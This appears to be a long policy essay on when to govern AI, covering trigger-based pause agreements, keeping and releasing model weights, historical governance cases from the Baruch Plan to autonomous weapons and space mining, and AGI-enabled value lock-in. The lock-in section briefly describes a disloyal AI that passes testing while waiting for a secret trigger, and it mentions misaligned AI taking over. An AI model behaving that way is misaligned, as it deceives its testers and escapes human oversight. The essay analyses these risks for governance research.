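Countries and companies could agree now to slow down later if AI reaches a certain level. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI research will become so dangerous that a pause would be worth 50 units, and that otherwise a pause would do 10 units of harm. A pause that starts in either case would be worth 2 units on average, while an agreement that starts one only in the dangerous case would be worth 10. Even if the trigger misses half of the dangerous cases and goes off in a tenth of the safe ones, the agreement would be worth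 4.2 units, not counting the effort of setting it up.

A trigger also makes agreement easier. A company that does not believe AI is close to dangerous levels can sign without expecting the obligations to take effect. It may try to withdraw or dispute the measurement when they are about to, so it helps to settle in advance who takes the measurement and what happens next. The trigger must also leave enough time to prepare. If inspectors need six months to set up their work, a trigger that goes off three months before the danger is too late.

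OpenAI proposed something similar on the day Amodei published his second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

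OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. This may be a poor trigger because, as Diario TI reports in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its score changing. Altman and Brockman also don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would give such powers to public agencies or licensed testers. That seems more likely to work when a lot of money is at stake, since companies have already abandoned safety pledges that only they could enforce.

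### Keeping old models and releasing new ones

Some choices can be kept open without slowing AI development. Deleting a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, is irreversible, but a developer can keep them instead. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed.

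Keeping old models protects any interests they may have and lets researchers go back to them to find out when a dangerous behavior first appeared. But a developer's promise to keep its models would end with the company, so if it went bankrupt, the models might disappear unless an archive or a buyer took over responsibility for them.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot get the copies back or force their owners to install a safeguard. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still restrict it, withdraw it, or publish the weights later. It could spend several months watching how people misuse the model before deciding whether to publish. This favours waiting when, for example, a model may help someone build a biological weapon.

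Waiting to publish a model's weights also has drawbacks. Published weights let independent researchers study a model much more closely, and users who run their own copies depend less on a few large companies. Withholding a model keeps the choice open only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how quickly downloadable models catch up, a single cautious company may give the world only a few extra months. If AI companies kept all their models to themselves for many years, the resulting concentration of power could become hard to reverse.

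Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it, except that the thieves may be the only outsiders with a copy. Anthropic gave better protection against theft as a reason for its training delay. Preventing theft also keeps a later slowdown possible, because governments can inspect a few large data centres but could not enforce a pause on dangerous models running on millions of ordinary computers.

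## Do opportunities to govern a technology close for good?

Buying time is useful only if the postponed measures will still be available afterwards. Most discussions of this start from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

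One of his examples was the car. In the first decade of the 20th century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. It could not have made a convincing case for limiting cars to prevent smog or traffic jams, because hardly anyone had experienced either.

Collingridge thought forecasts would stay too poor to rely on, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply after finding a mistake. People often quote his dilemma as an argument for acting early, but that was not his conclusion. The dilemma also concerns the cost and speed of change, so a change that has become expensive may still be possible.

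### What closes a window

Changing a technology costs more once equipment has been installed. If a million machines follow the same standard, whoever improves it has to adapt or replace all of them, often at about the same time, because old machines may not work with new ones.

Limiting a technology becomes politically harder once companies and armed forces depend on it, because they have money and a strong reason to oppose limits. Before the technology exists, many of the people who will profit from it do not yet know that they will.

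A government can scrap machines and compensate companies, but it cannot make people forget a method, so know-how is harder to deal with. The government can still control rare materials that the method requires or punish certain uses. Agreement also becomes harder once the winner is known, because the winner has little reason to accept terms it would have welcomed while the outcome was uncertain.

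These obstacles can appear at different times. A scientific paper or a spy can spread know-how years before anyone has built anything, while equipment becomes an obstacle only after people have bought a lot of it. So the opportunity for one measure may close long before the opportunity for another, even when both concern the same technology.

### The bomb and the ice

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling atomic weapons to the United Nations (UN). An international authority would own or control everything that could lead to an atomic bomb, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs first.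 That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The UN never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 offered a chance to keep nuclear weapons out of national hands altogether, though that chance may never have been real. The technology was still new, but the United States already had the bomb and was proposing to disarm last, and Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build one in August 1945. Governments returned to the problem in 1968 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their weapons and most others eventually renounced them. Nine states now have about 12,000 warheads between them. That is much worse than what Baruch proposed, but much better than what President Kennedy feared in 1963, which was that as many as 25 countries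 might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

Efforts to govern Antarctica went better. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of it, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries agreed to keep soldiers and nuclear explosions away and to freeze the territorial claims without deciding who was right. They left out mining because they could not agree on it.

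That omission did little harm. Governments left the question open for 29 years. In 1988 they agreed on rules that would have allowed mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the treaty's members banned mining instead. Almost nobody lost anything by the reversal, because there were no mines to close. The ice probably mattered as much as the diplomacy, since it made mining unprofitable throughout. If machines made Antarctic mining cheap, the ban would come under much more pressure.

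### Two treaties about the Moon

Governments opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing. It bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, and ground-based missiles could already do most of what nuclear weapons in orbit could have done. More than 110 countries have joined, including every major space power.

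The Moon Agreement followed in 1979, when nobody could mine the Moon. It makes the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international system for sharing the benefits when mining is about to become feasible. That condition is the kind of trigger people now propose for AI. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Even before there was an industry, an organised group of American enthusiasts for settling space, the L5 Society, lobbied against the agreement because they thought it would deter private investment.

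Both treaties came out of the same UN committee well before any mining, so timing alone cannot explain why the earlier one attracted so many more members. The earlier treaty barred every member from doing something that no country could yet do, while the later one required members to share what they found on the Moon, which mattered most to the countries likeliest to mine it. By 1979 only Americans had landed there, so the United States seemed likely to give up the most.

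### Scientists and soldiers who agreed early

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met the following February at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued similar guidelines in 1976. It began relaxing them within about three years, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

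The early rules were stricter than necessary, but correcting them took only a few years and little money. Collingridge thought people should prefer mistakes that can be corrected this easily. The conference had an easy task because its organisers left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Such a conference might not have been possible much later. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas by then many scientists in the field worked for companies.

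In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban came just in time, as a Chinese company had begun to market such a weapon that year. The Pentagon cancelled an American one that autumn, and armies do not seem to have used blinding lasers on any scale since. Governments had little to lose by agreeing, because their armies could keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

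### Rules that came late and worked

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. By 1987 factories were making roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Governments agreed that year, in the Montreal Protocol, to halve production, and they soon strengthened that to a complete phase-out. Every country has since joined the protocol.

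Installed equipment and organised interests initially hindered controls on CFCs, but neither obstacle lasted. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell the substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined and paid poorer countries to switch. The delay still did harm, because CFCs remain in the air for decades. An international scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066. Some substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

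Banning landmines took more effort. By the 1990s most armies owned them, and tens of millions were in the ground. The UN estimated at the time that a mine cost as little as $3 to make and $300 to $1,000 to remove. In 1996 members of the convention that had banned blinding lasers agreed only on tighter rules for mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write their own ban, and 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months later.

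More than 160 countries eventually joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and they destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join, though the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the treaty's first 20 years. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Governments had given up a weapon that militaries had used for decades, but some reversed that decision when they felt threatened.

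### An internet without identity checks

The early internet connected a small number of computers, run by people who mostly trusted one another. The email standard of 1982 let any computer put any sender's name on a message. In 1989 networks began adopting a standard for telling each other which addresses they could reach, and it also had no way to check whether those claims were true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally made it unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

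Engineers know how to fix both problems, but equipment already in use makes the fixes hard to adopt. A company that rejected all unverified email in 1995 would have received almost no email. Engineers have therefore added optional checks on top of the old standards, and these have spread slowly. It took until 2024 for signed records to cover about half of the internet's routes. Email improved faster once a few companies handled most of it, because senders had to meet those companies' requirements. Also in 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages.

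The designers may still have been right to leave out identity checks in 1982. The necessary cryptography was only a few years old and computers were slow, so a stricter standard might have lost out to a simpler one. But the case weakens the suggestion that early internet rules lasted only because they were good enough. People have known for decades that this part was not good enough, and they are still replacing it.

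### Autonomous weapons at the end of 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN since 2013. In Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a diplomat says the discussions began with "a concern of the future" that has since become a current issue. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts had agreed by September 2026 on what an international instrument might contain, but had not decided whether it should be binding.

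Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is broad. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate rules, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The committee's first resolution on the subject passed by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That resolution asked mainly for a report, so support has held up even though the request is now much more demanding. However, the United States, which did not vote against the 2023 resolution, voted against this one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the Assembly avoided ordering negotiations in 2024 because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously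 opposed them.

In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their review conference, which takes place every five years. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations, and 95 of the 128 members supported a treaty, according to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*. The United States instead offered five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later insisted that the final text not mention negotiating a binding treaty.

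The members reached a compromise on 21 November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that they will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insists that a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity.

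It is less clear that the convention's members had missed their last chance to act on killer robots, although WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the talks were seen that way. The previous review conference, in December 2021, also ended without a mandate to negotiate. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said then that hope of progress within the convention had vanished. In 2026 the members agreed to more than they had in 2021. They also don't have to wait until 2031 to go further, since they gave the expert group its 2023 mandate at an ordinary meeting rather than a review conference.

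Campaigners fear a more gradual closing. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International wants negotiations to begin before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, experts see no evidence yet that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Activists quoted by WFTV think armies have already used them in a few cases. On either account, widespread use has not begun. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It would restrict the rest, including equipment that has been in use for decades, such as the missile defences on warships.

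Know-how may be the more serious obstacle. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, points out in WUWM that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones. A remotely piloted drone may need little more than new software to choose its own targets. Inspectors could count drones but would find it hard to tell which software each would run in a war. A treaty could still stop armies from openly ordering such weapons and training soldiers to rely on them, but this becomes harder once armies have planned their defences around the weapons.

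Even the warnings mostly describe control becoming harder rather than impossible. The News International ran the headline *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, which goes further than the official it quotes, Cordula Droege. She said that controlling unregulated weapons later would be "much more difficult".

Another barrier is that the convention's members decide by consensus. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, there would be only about a 28 per cent chance that all of them would accept it. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, though that leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions. China says it would support a binding treaty once conditions have matured, but that could put off the decision indefinitely.

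Some observers would therefore negotiate a treaty outside the convention, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Canada did that with mines. Diplomats objected in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if the countries that make autonomous weapons stayed out, but the record on mines only partly supports that objection. Countries outside a treaty may still change their behaviour once most of the world treats a weapon as shameful. However, armies expect far more from autonomous weapons than they did from mines or blinding lasers, so shame would be less likely to deter countries from using them. A treaty still looks possible in the 2030s, though probably with narrower bans or without the largest producers.

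### Who may own what they dig up in space

The Outer Space Treaty stops a country from owning the Moon, but lawyers disagree about whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts there. In Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026), a UN official lists the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Brazil among the states that have been drafting or adopting their own laws on this question. Luxembourg's 2017 law lets companies own what they extract, based on the interpretation that the treaty forbids only claims to the celestial body itself.

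A UN working group is trying to agree on common principles for space resource activities, though these will only be recommendations. It published a first draft, the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), in March of that year, and UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* lists three updates by December. Its leaders were to circulate a consolidated version by early September 2026. The group then planned to hold up to six meetings from 24 September, hoping to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, a transcript of the parent committee's session.

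Countries likely to profit from space resources are again at odds with the rest. In July, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that only a few countries can extract these resources, which could leave others without fair access. It wants the benefits to go to all humankind. The Moon Agreement promised something similar, but the leading space powers would not accept it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting now on a legal framework for property claims in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which could suddenly make space resources valuable. The UN official says the working group began in 2022, so it will have taken five years to produce optional principles if it finishes on time. If technology advanced ten times as fast, those five years would contain half a century of progress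 at today's pace. A country could go from its first mine to an unbeatable lead while diplomats were still drafting the principles.

People who sort tasks by when they are needed reply that almost all the value of space resources lies far in the future. Nobody mines the Moon or an asteroid commercially today, and nobody knows whether ice, metal or room for solar panels will matter most. Later negotiators should have the answer, and much better help. A bad early agreement can also make a later one harder to reach. In an April 2020 order encouraging Americans to mine in space, President Trump rejected the Moon Agreement and told diplomats to object to any attempt to treat it as customary international law.

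Rules that stopped anyone from making a claim worked well early, both in Antarctica and in the Outer Space Treaty. The Moon Agreement was an attempt to set how states would share the gains from mining, and hardly any states joined. So it seems sensible to seek an interim rule now and decide later how to divide the gains. For example, governments could agree that anything a company extracts before a full treaty will count towards its country's eventual share. Mining could then begin without giving countries a reason to rush, and governments wouldn't yet have to decide how large the shares should be.

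A holding rule would still depend on the strongest country continuing to obey it. Any member can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but it has no general ban on conventional weapons there, and a country with enough conventional weapons in orbit might be able to defend whatever it took. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* reports that in August 2026 the European Union called for further binding agreements to prevent an arms race in space. Anyone worried about a sudden grab for resources might reasonably give those agreements priority over property law.

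The two sides disagree mainly about how fast space industry will grow. If it grows over several decades, governments can keep adjusting the rules, as they did in Antarctica. But if one country could gain an overwhelming lead within two or three years, only rules already in place would have any chance of restraining it.

### Reading the cases together

The table lists what was open in each case, what closed it or threatened to, and what happened afterwards.

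| Case | What was open | What closed or threatened it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Keeping nuclear weapons out of national hands | A known leader, distrust, then a second arsenal | Partly reopened in 1968; nine nuclear states remain |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Keeping soldiers out and leaving mining undecided | Rival claims, but no industry | Stayed open; members banned mining in 1991 |
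| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Stopping countries from claiming the Moon | The race to land there | Still in force, but ownership of extracted material is unclear |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Safety rules written by scientists | Commercial interests, which grew afterwards | Regulators cheaply relaxed rules that were too strict |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Sharing the gains from mining | Opposition from likely winners | Few members; the UN is drafting optional principles |
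| Internet protocols, 1980s | Building in checks on identity | Installed equipment | Partly reopened, after some 40 years of additions |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Preventing damage to the ozone layer | A large industry and its equipment | Reopened; Antarctic ozone recovers around 2066 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A ban before armies used them | First sales | Banned in time |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Preventing mass use of mines | Stockpiles and military habit | Partly reopened; costly clearance, and some members leaving |
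| Autonomous weapons | Binding limits before widespread use | Military interests and spreading know-how | Talks continue until 2028 |
| Space resources | Common rules before mining | National laws and a possible leader | Optional principles due by 2027 |

People can still control a technology once it is established, as they did when they phased out CFCs after building an industry on them. Acting early is not always enough, as the Moon Agreement shows. These cases also make it hard to treat a late success as proof that waiting was harmless, since other people suffered damaged skin or lost legs because of the delay.

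These cases cannot show how often opportunities to govern a technology close for good. People remember treaties that succeeded or failed dramatically, and seldom remember measures that nobody proposed in time. Even if the nine settled cases were a random sample, and none of the opportunities had closed permanently, the true rate of permanent closure could still be one in four. At that rate, a random sample of nine would include no permanent closures about one time in 13.

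Timing is also hard to separate from other factors. Blinding lasers were easy to ban partly because armies hardly wanted them, and CFCs partly because they had substitutes. Comparisons are more useful when they hold some of these factors fixed. The two Moon treaties share a subject and a negotiating forum, so their different terms plausibly explain their different fates. Members of one convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, settled for tighter rules on mines in 1996 and could not agree to negotiate on autonomous weapons in 2026. All three decisions needed consensus, so the outcomes probably differed largely because the main military powers wanted some of these weapons more than others.

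None of the nine settled cases produced a winner that could keep its position without others' cooperation. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building one, and it had only a few bombs and no sure way of finding every Soviet laboratory. A country far ahead in AI might not face the same limits. The fact that governments have usually regained some ability to govern a technology is therefore weaker evidence about that case than about drones or mining rights.

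## How the prospect of lock-in bears on decisions now

Governments phased out CFCs and banned most landmines partly because the companies and armies that opposed these measures could not resist forever. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would let people resist change for far longer, and that with enough effort somebody could use it to preserve a constitution, a religion or a ban on certain weapons for millions of years.

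They claim that this is feasible but say much less about whether anyone will do it. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He responds to the objection that the effects of anything people do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will fade over the centuries. He compares history, which has been in constant flux so far, to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He expects about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be (measured as variance) to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

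### Storing a goal without drift

Laws and scriptures can last for centuries, but nobody can ask the people who wrote them what they meant. A court that applies the American constitution to drones has to guess what James Madison would have thought. AGI could make a much fuller record possible. A constitution's founders could discuss thousands of hard cases with an artificial mind, and later generations could start up the original copy of that mind and ask it what the founders intended.

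Computers can copy such a mind almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others. If the computer keeps three copies and uses the value that most of them share, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03 per cent. With nine copies, it falls to about one in 80 million. A fire or a meteorite could destroy many copies at once, so the founders would also keep some on other continents.

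Copying an AI's goal perfectly does not settle how the goal applies to new situations. A governing AI has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals, as happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting unaltered copies of the AI for important decisions, telling them the facts in different orders and comparing their verdicts. If the copies disagreed, the institution could refuse to consider the question or, in an extreme case, halt all research in philosophy and technology. But a society that halted research might fall behind any rival that continued.

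Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that waits for a signal its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The three researchers are less sure about preventing this kind of failure than about storing information, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

All of this assumes that people can align AI. Lock-in would need only an easier version of alignment, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods. If people failed even at that, misaligned AI might take over, perhaps permanently. A different objection is that careful reflection might eventually lead every institution to similar values. An institution's initial values would then matter much less, unless it refused to reflect.

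### Enforcing it without people

Human institutions also change because the people who run them die, lose faith or rebel. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A government could get a similar result from AI officials and soldiers trained to uphold its constitution. It could also design new minds that supported it, and would then have few dissidents to monitor.

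It is unclear how much rulers' deaths have mattered so far. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons first, and an immortal one would still need to prevent coups and revolutions. Automating the army and the police therefore looks more important for lock-in than extending rulers' lives.

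Constant surveillance would be expensive at first. In 2022, renting chips that could perhaps match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching one person around the clock with an AI running on those chips would have cost about $88,000 a year, and there were only enough chips to watch a few million people. The price of computation has fallen between 6- and 300-fold per decade. Another decade of such progress would bring the yearly cost to between $290 and $14,600 per person, and many governments could not afford the higher figure.

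People may also not want lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal even they could never change. MacAskill thinks some people would try, because rulers have so often tried to wipe out competing beliefs. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such purges show that rulers want to defeat their rivals, but are weaker evidence that rulers would give up the freedom to change their own minds.

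### Keeping out rivals

Outsiders have ended many regimes that looked secure at home. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. A world government, or a country that dominated all the others, would face no outsiders able to overthrow it. Lock-in is also possible among several powers, if defence becomes so much easier than attack that none of them can conquer another.

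Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways around both. MacAskill replies that such breakthroughs cannot continue once people have invented nearly everything they can. Nobody knows how far away that is. Concentrating power also creates new weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues are mainly unsure about hacking, which might damage a very centralised system worldwide. They worry less about natural disasters, citing an estimate that these have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ruining civilisation. Even at that rate, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. One run by AI could also survive without sunlight or crops.

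A regime could secure its future in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are safe for ten years use that time to make themselves safe for another 20, then another 40, and so on. This works only if the risk of failure keeps shrinking from one period to the next. If every period carries a 10 per cent chance of collapse, however long it is, the regime has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which together last about 10,000 years, and it will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

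The case that lock-in could happen is still less developed than its importance warrants. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admits in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". Storing information for a very long time looks achievable, but keeping AI loyal for that long and eliminating every rival are much less certain.

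### Whether an early norm lasts until then

Even if lock-in happens, a decision made today can shape it only if the decision's effects last until then. Suppose governments adopt a norm that no AI system may have hidden loyalties, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody overturns it. The norm then survives t years with probability 0.9^t, or (1 − a)^t if the yearly chance is a. The table shows how much the date of lock-in matters.

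| Yearly chance that someone overturns the norm | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% | practically never |

If a norm has a 10 per cent chance of being lost each year, it is more than 100 times as likely to survive until a lock-in five years away as until one 50 years away. People who disagree about whether early rules matter may therefore agree about how fragile the rules are and disagree only about when lock-in will happen.

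When the date of lock-in is uncertain, a norm's chance of lasting until then is the average of its chances of lasting to each possible date. If lock-in is equally likely to be 5, 20 or 50 years away, that average is 24 per cent for a fragile norm. Using the average wait of 25 years instead would give only about 7 per cent. More than four fifths of the 24 per cent comes from the five-year case, so somebody who adopts a fragile norm for the sake of lock-in is relying mostly on lock-in coming soon.

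A norm's estimated chance of lasting also rises when people are unsure how fragile it is. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 18 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of lasting 50 years is now about 18 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the yearly risk is 2 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure is right only for a norm that people know to be fragile.

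### Later events that cancel earlier ones

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a more general model of how the effects of present actions fade. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it stays there. Two kinds of event can cancel the effect, so that the original action no longer makes a difference. A negative event ends the better state, as when a later government repeals a good law. A positive event brings about the better state anyway, as when a country that had rejected the law adopts it ten years later.

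A norm can survive without having made much difference. If a world without the norm against hidden loyalties had a 10 per cent chance each year of adopting it, having the norm now would raise the chance of having it in five years by only 33 percentage points, even though the norm would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving that long without a break. After 20 years the difference would be about one percentage point.

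Tarsney calls the yearly rate of such events r, so the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). The expected value of an attempt is how much it raises the chance of the better state, multiplied by the sum of the later yearly benefits, each weighted by e^(−rt). If the benefit is the same every year and there is no end date, that sum is the yearly benefit divided by r. Halving the rate of cancelling events is then worth as much as doubling the yearly benefit.

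Thornley's main example is spending $1 million on pandemic research that might prevent extinction. In *Summary*, a short account of the later version of the paper, he compares this with spending the money on public health in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. If humanity eventually settles other stars, the research does more expected good as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, the limit is about once every 83 million years on cautious assumptions and once every 170 years on more generous ones. A norm with a 10 per cent chance of being overturned each year lasts about ten years on average, far too short to meet any of these limits.

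Tarsney notes in the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), that the model also applies to lasting improvements in political institutions or moral values. These would usually score lower in the model than preventing extinction because they are easier to reverse, as when a parliament repeals a law. Even human extinction may not end civilisation permanently, though. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a new civilisation. If no intelligent life ever returned to Earth, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

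Lock-in would be a sudden fall in r. Tarsney holds r constant from 1,000 years in the future onward, partly for simplicity, and acknowledges that this leaves out sharp drops. If r drops sharply, an early norm only has to survive the turbulent years before lock-in and could then last almost indefinitely. Without such a drop, a norm with a 10 per cent yearly risk of ending has practically no chance of lasting 1,000 years, and people should judge it by what it achieves in its first decade or so.

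### Act early, stay flexible or improve who decides

The obvious conclusion is to set good rules before lock-in makes bad ones permanent. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for lock-in exists, and that someone might already be able to start the process. He suggests that America's founders may turn out to have started it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideals into institutions that AI enforces.

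If lock-in is 20 years away, acting now looks much less attractive. A norm with a 10 per cent risk of being lost each year has a 12 per cent chance of surviving until then if adopted now, and a 59 per cent chance if adopted in 15 years. But nobody knows when lock-in will come, and the opportunity to adopt the norm may be gone later, so it can be better to adopt it now and keep defending it. Cutting the yearly risk to 5 per cent would triple its chance of lasting 20 years, to 36 per cent. Even at the 10 per cent risk, and even if lock-in never comes, the norm would do good for about ten years on average. It therefore seems wise to favour early rules whose benefits over ten years would outweigh their drawbacks, as is probably true of rules against hidden loyalties.

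Other people fear making a mistake permanent, and would avoid locking anything in until they know more. Finnveden and colleagues describe a compromise: an institution that is stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as votes or moral reflection. People could start with a few basic protections and take hundreds of years to decide the rest. MacAskill warns that even minimal norms could lead step by step to a much fuller lock-in. Restraint also works only if everyone practises it, and a government that expects a rival to entrench fascism may think it reckless to leave its own values unprotected.

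A distant lock-in weakens the arguments for both restraint and haste. An ordinary law with a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving until lock-in is unlikely to become a permanent mistake. If lock-in never comes, people who rejected a useful law for fear of making it permanent will have lost its benefits for nothing. Restraint makes most sense for arrangements designed to be permanent, such as a treaty enforced by AI or a division of other star systems. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open in space for this reason, and because nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System.

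People can also focus on who will be in charge and how they will decide, instead of on the rules. MacAskill's proposals in *Better Futures* include collective decision-making and empowering responsible actors. He thinks people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic, and that they would never have to listen to an opposing argument.

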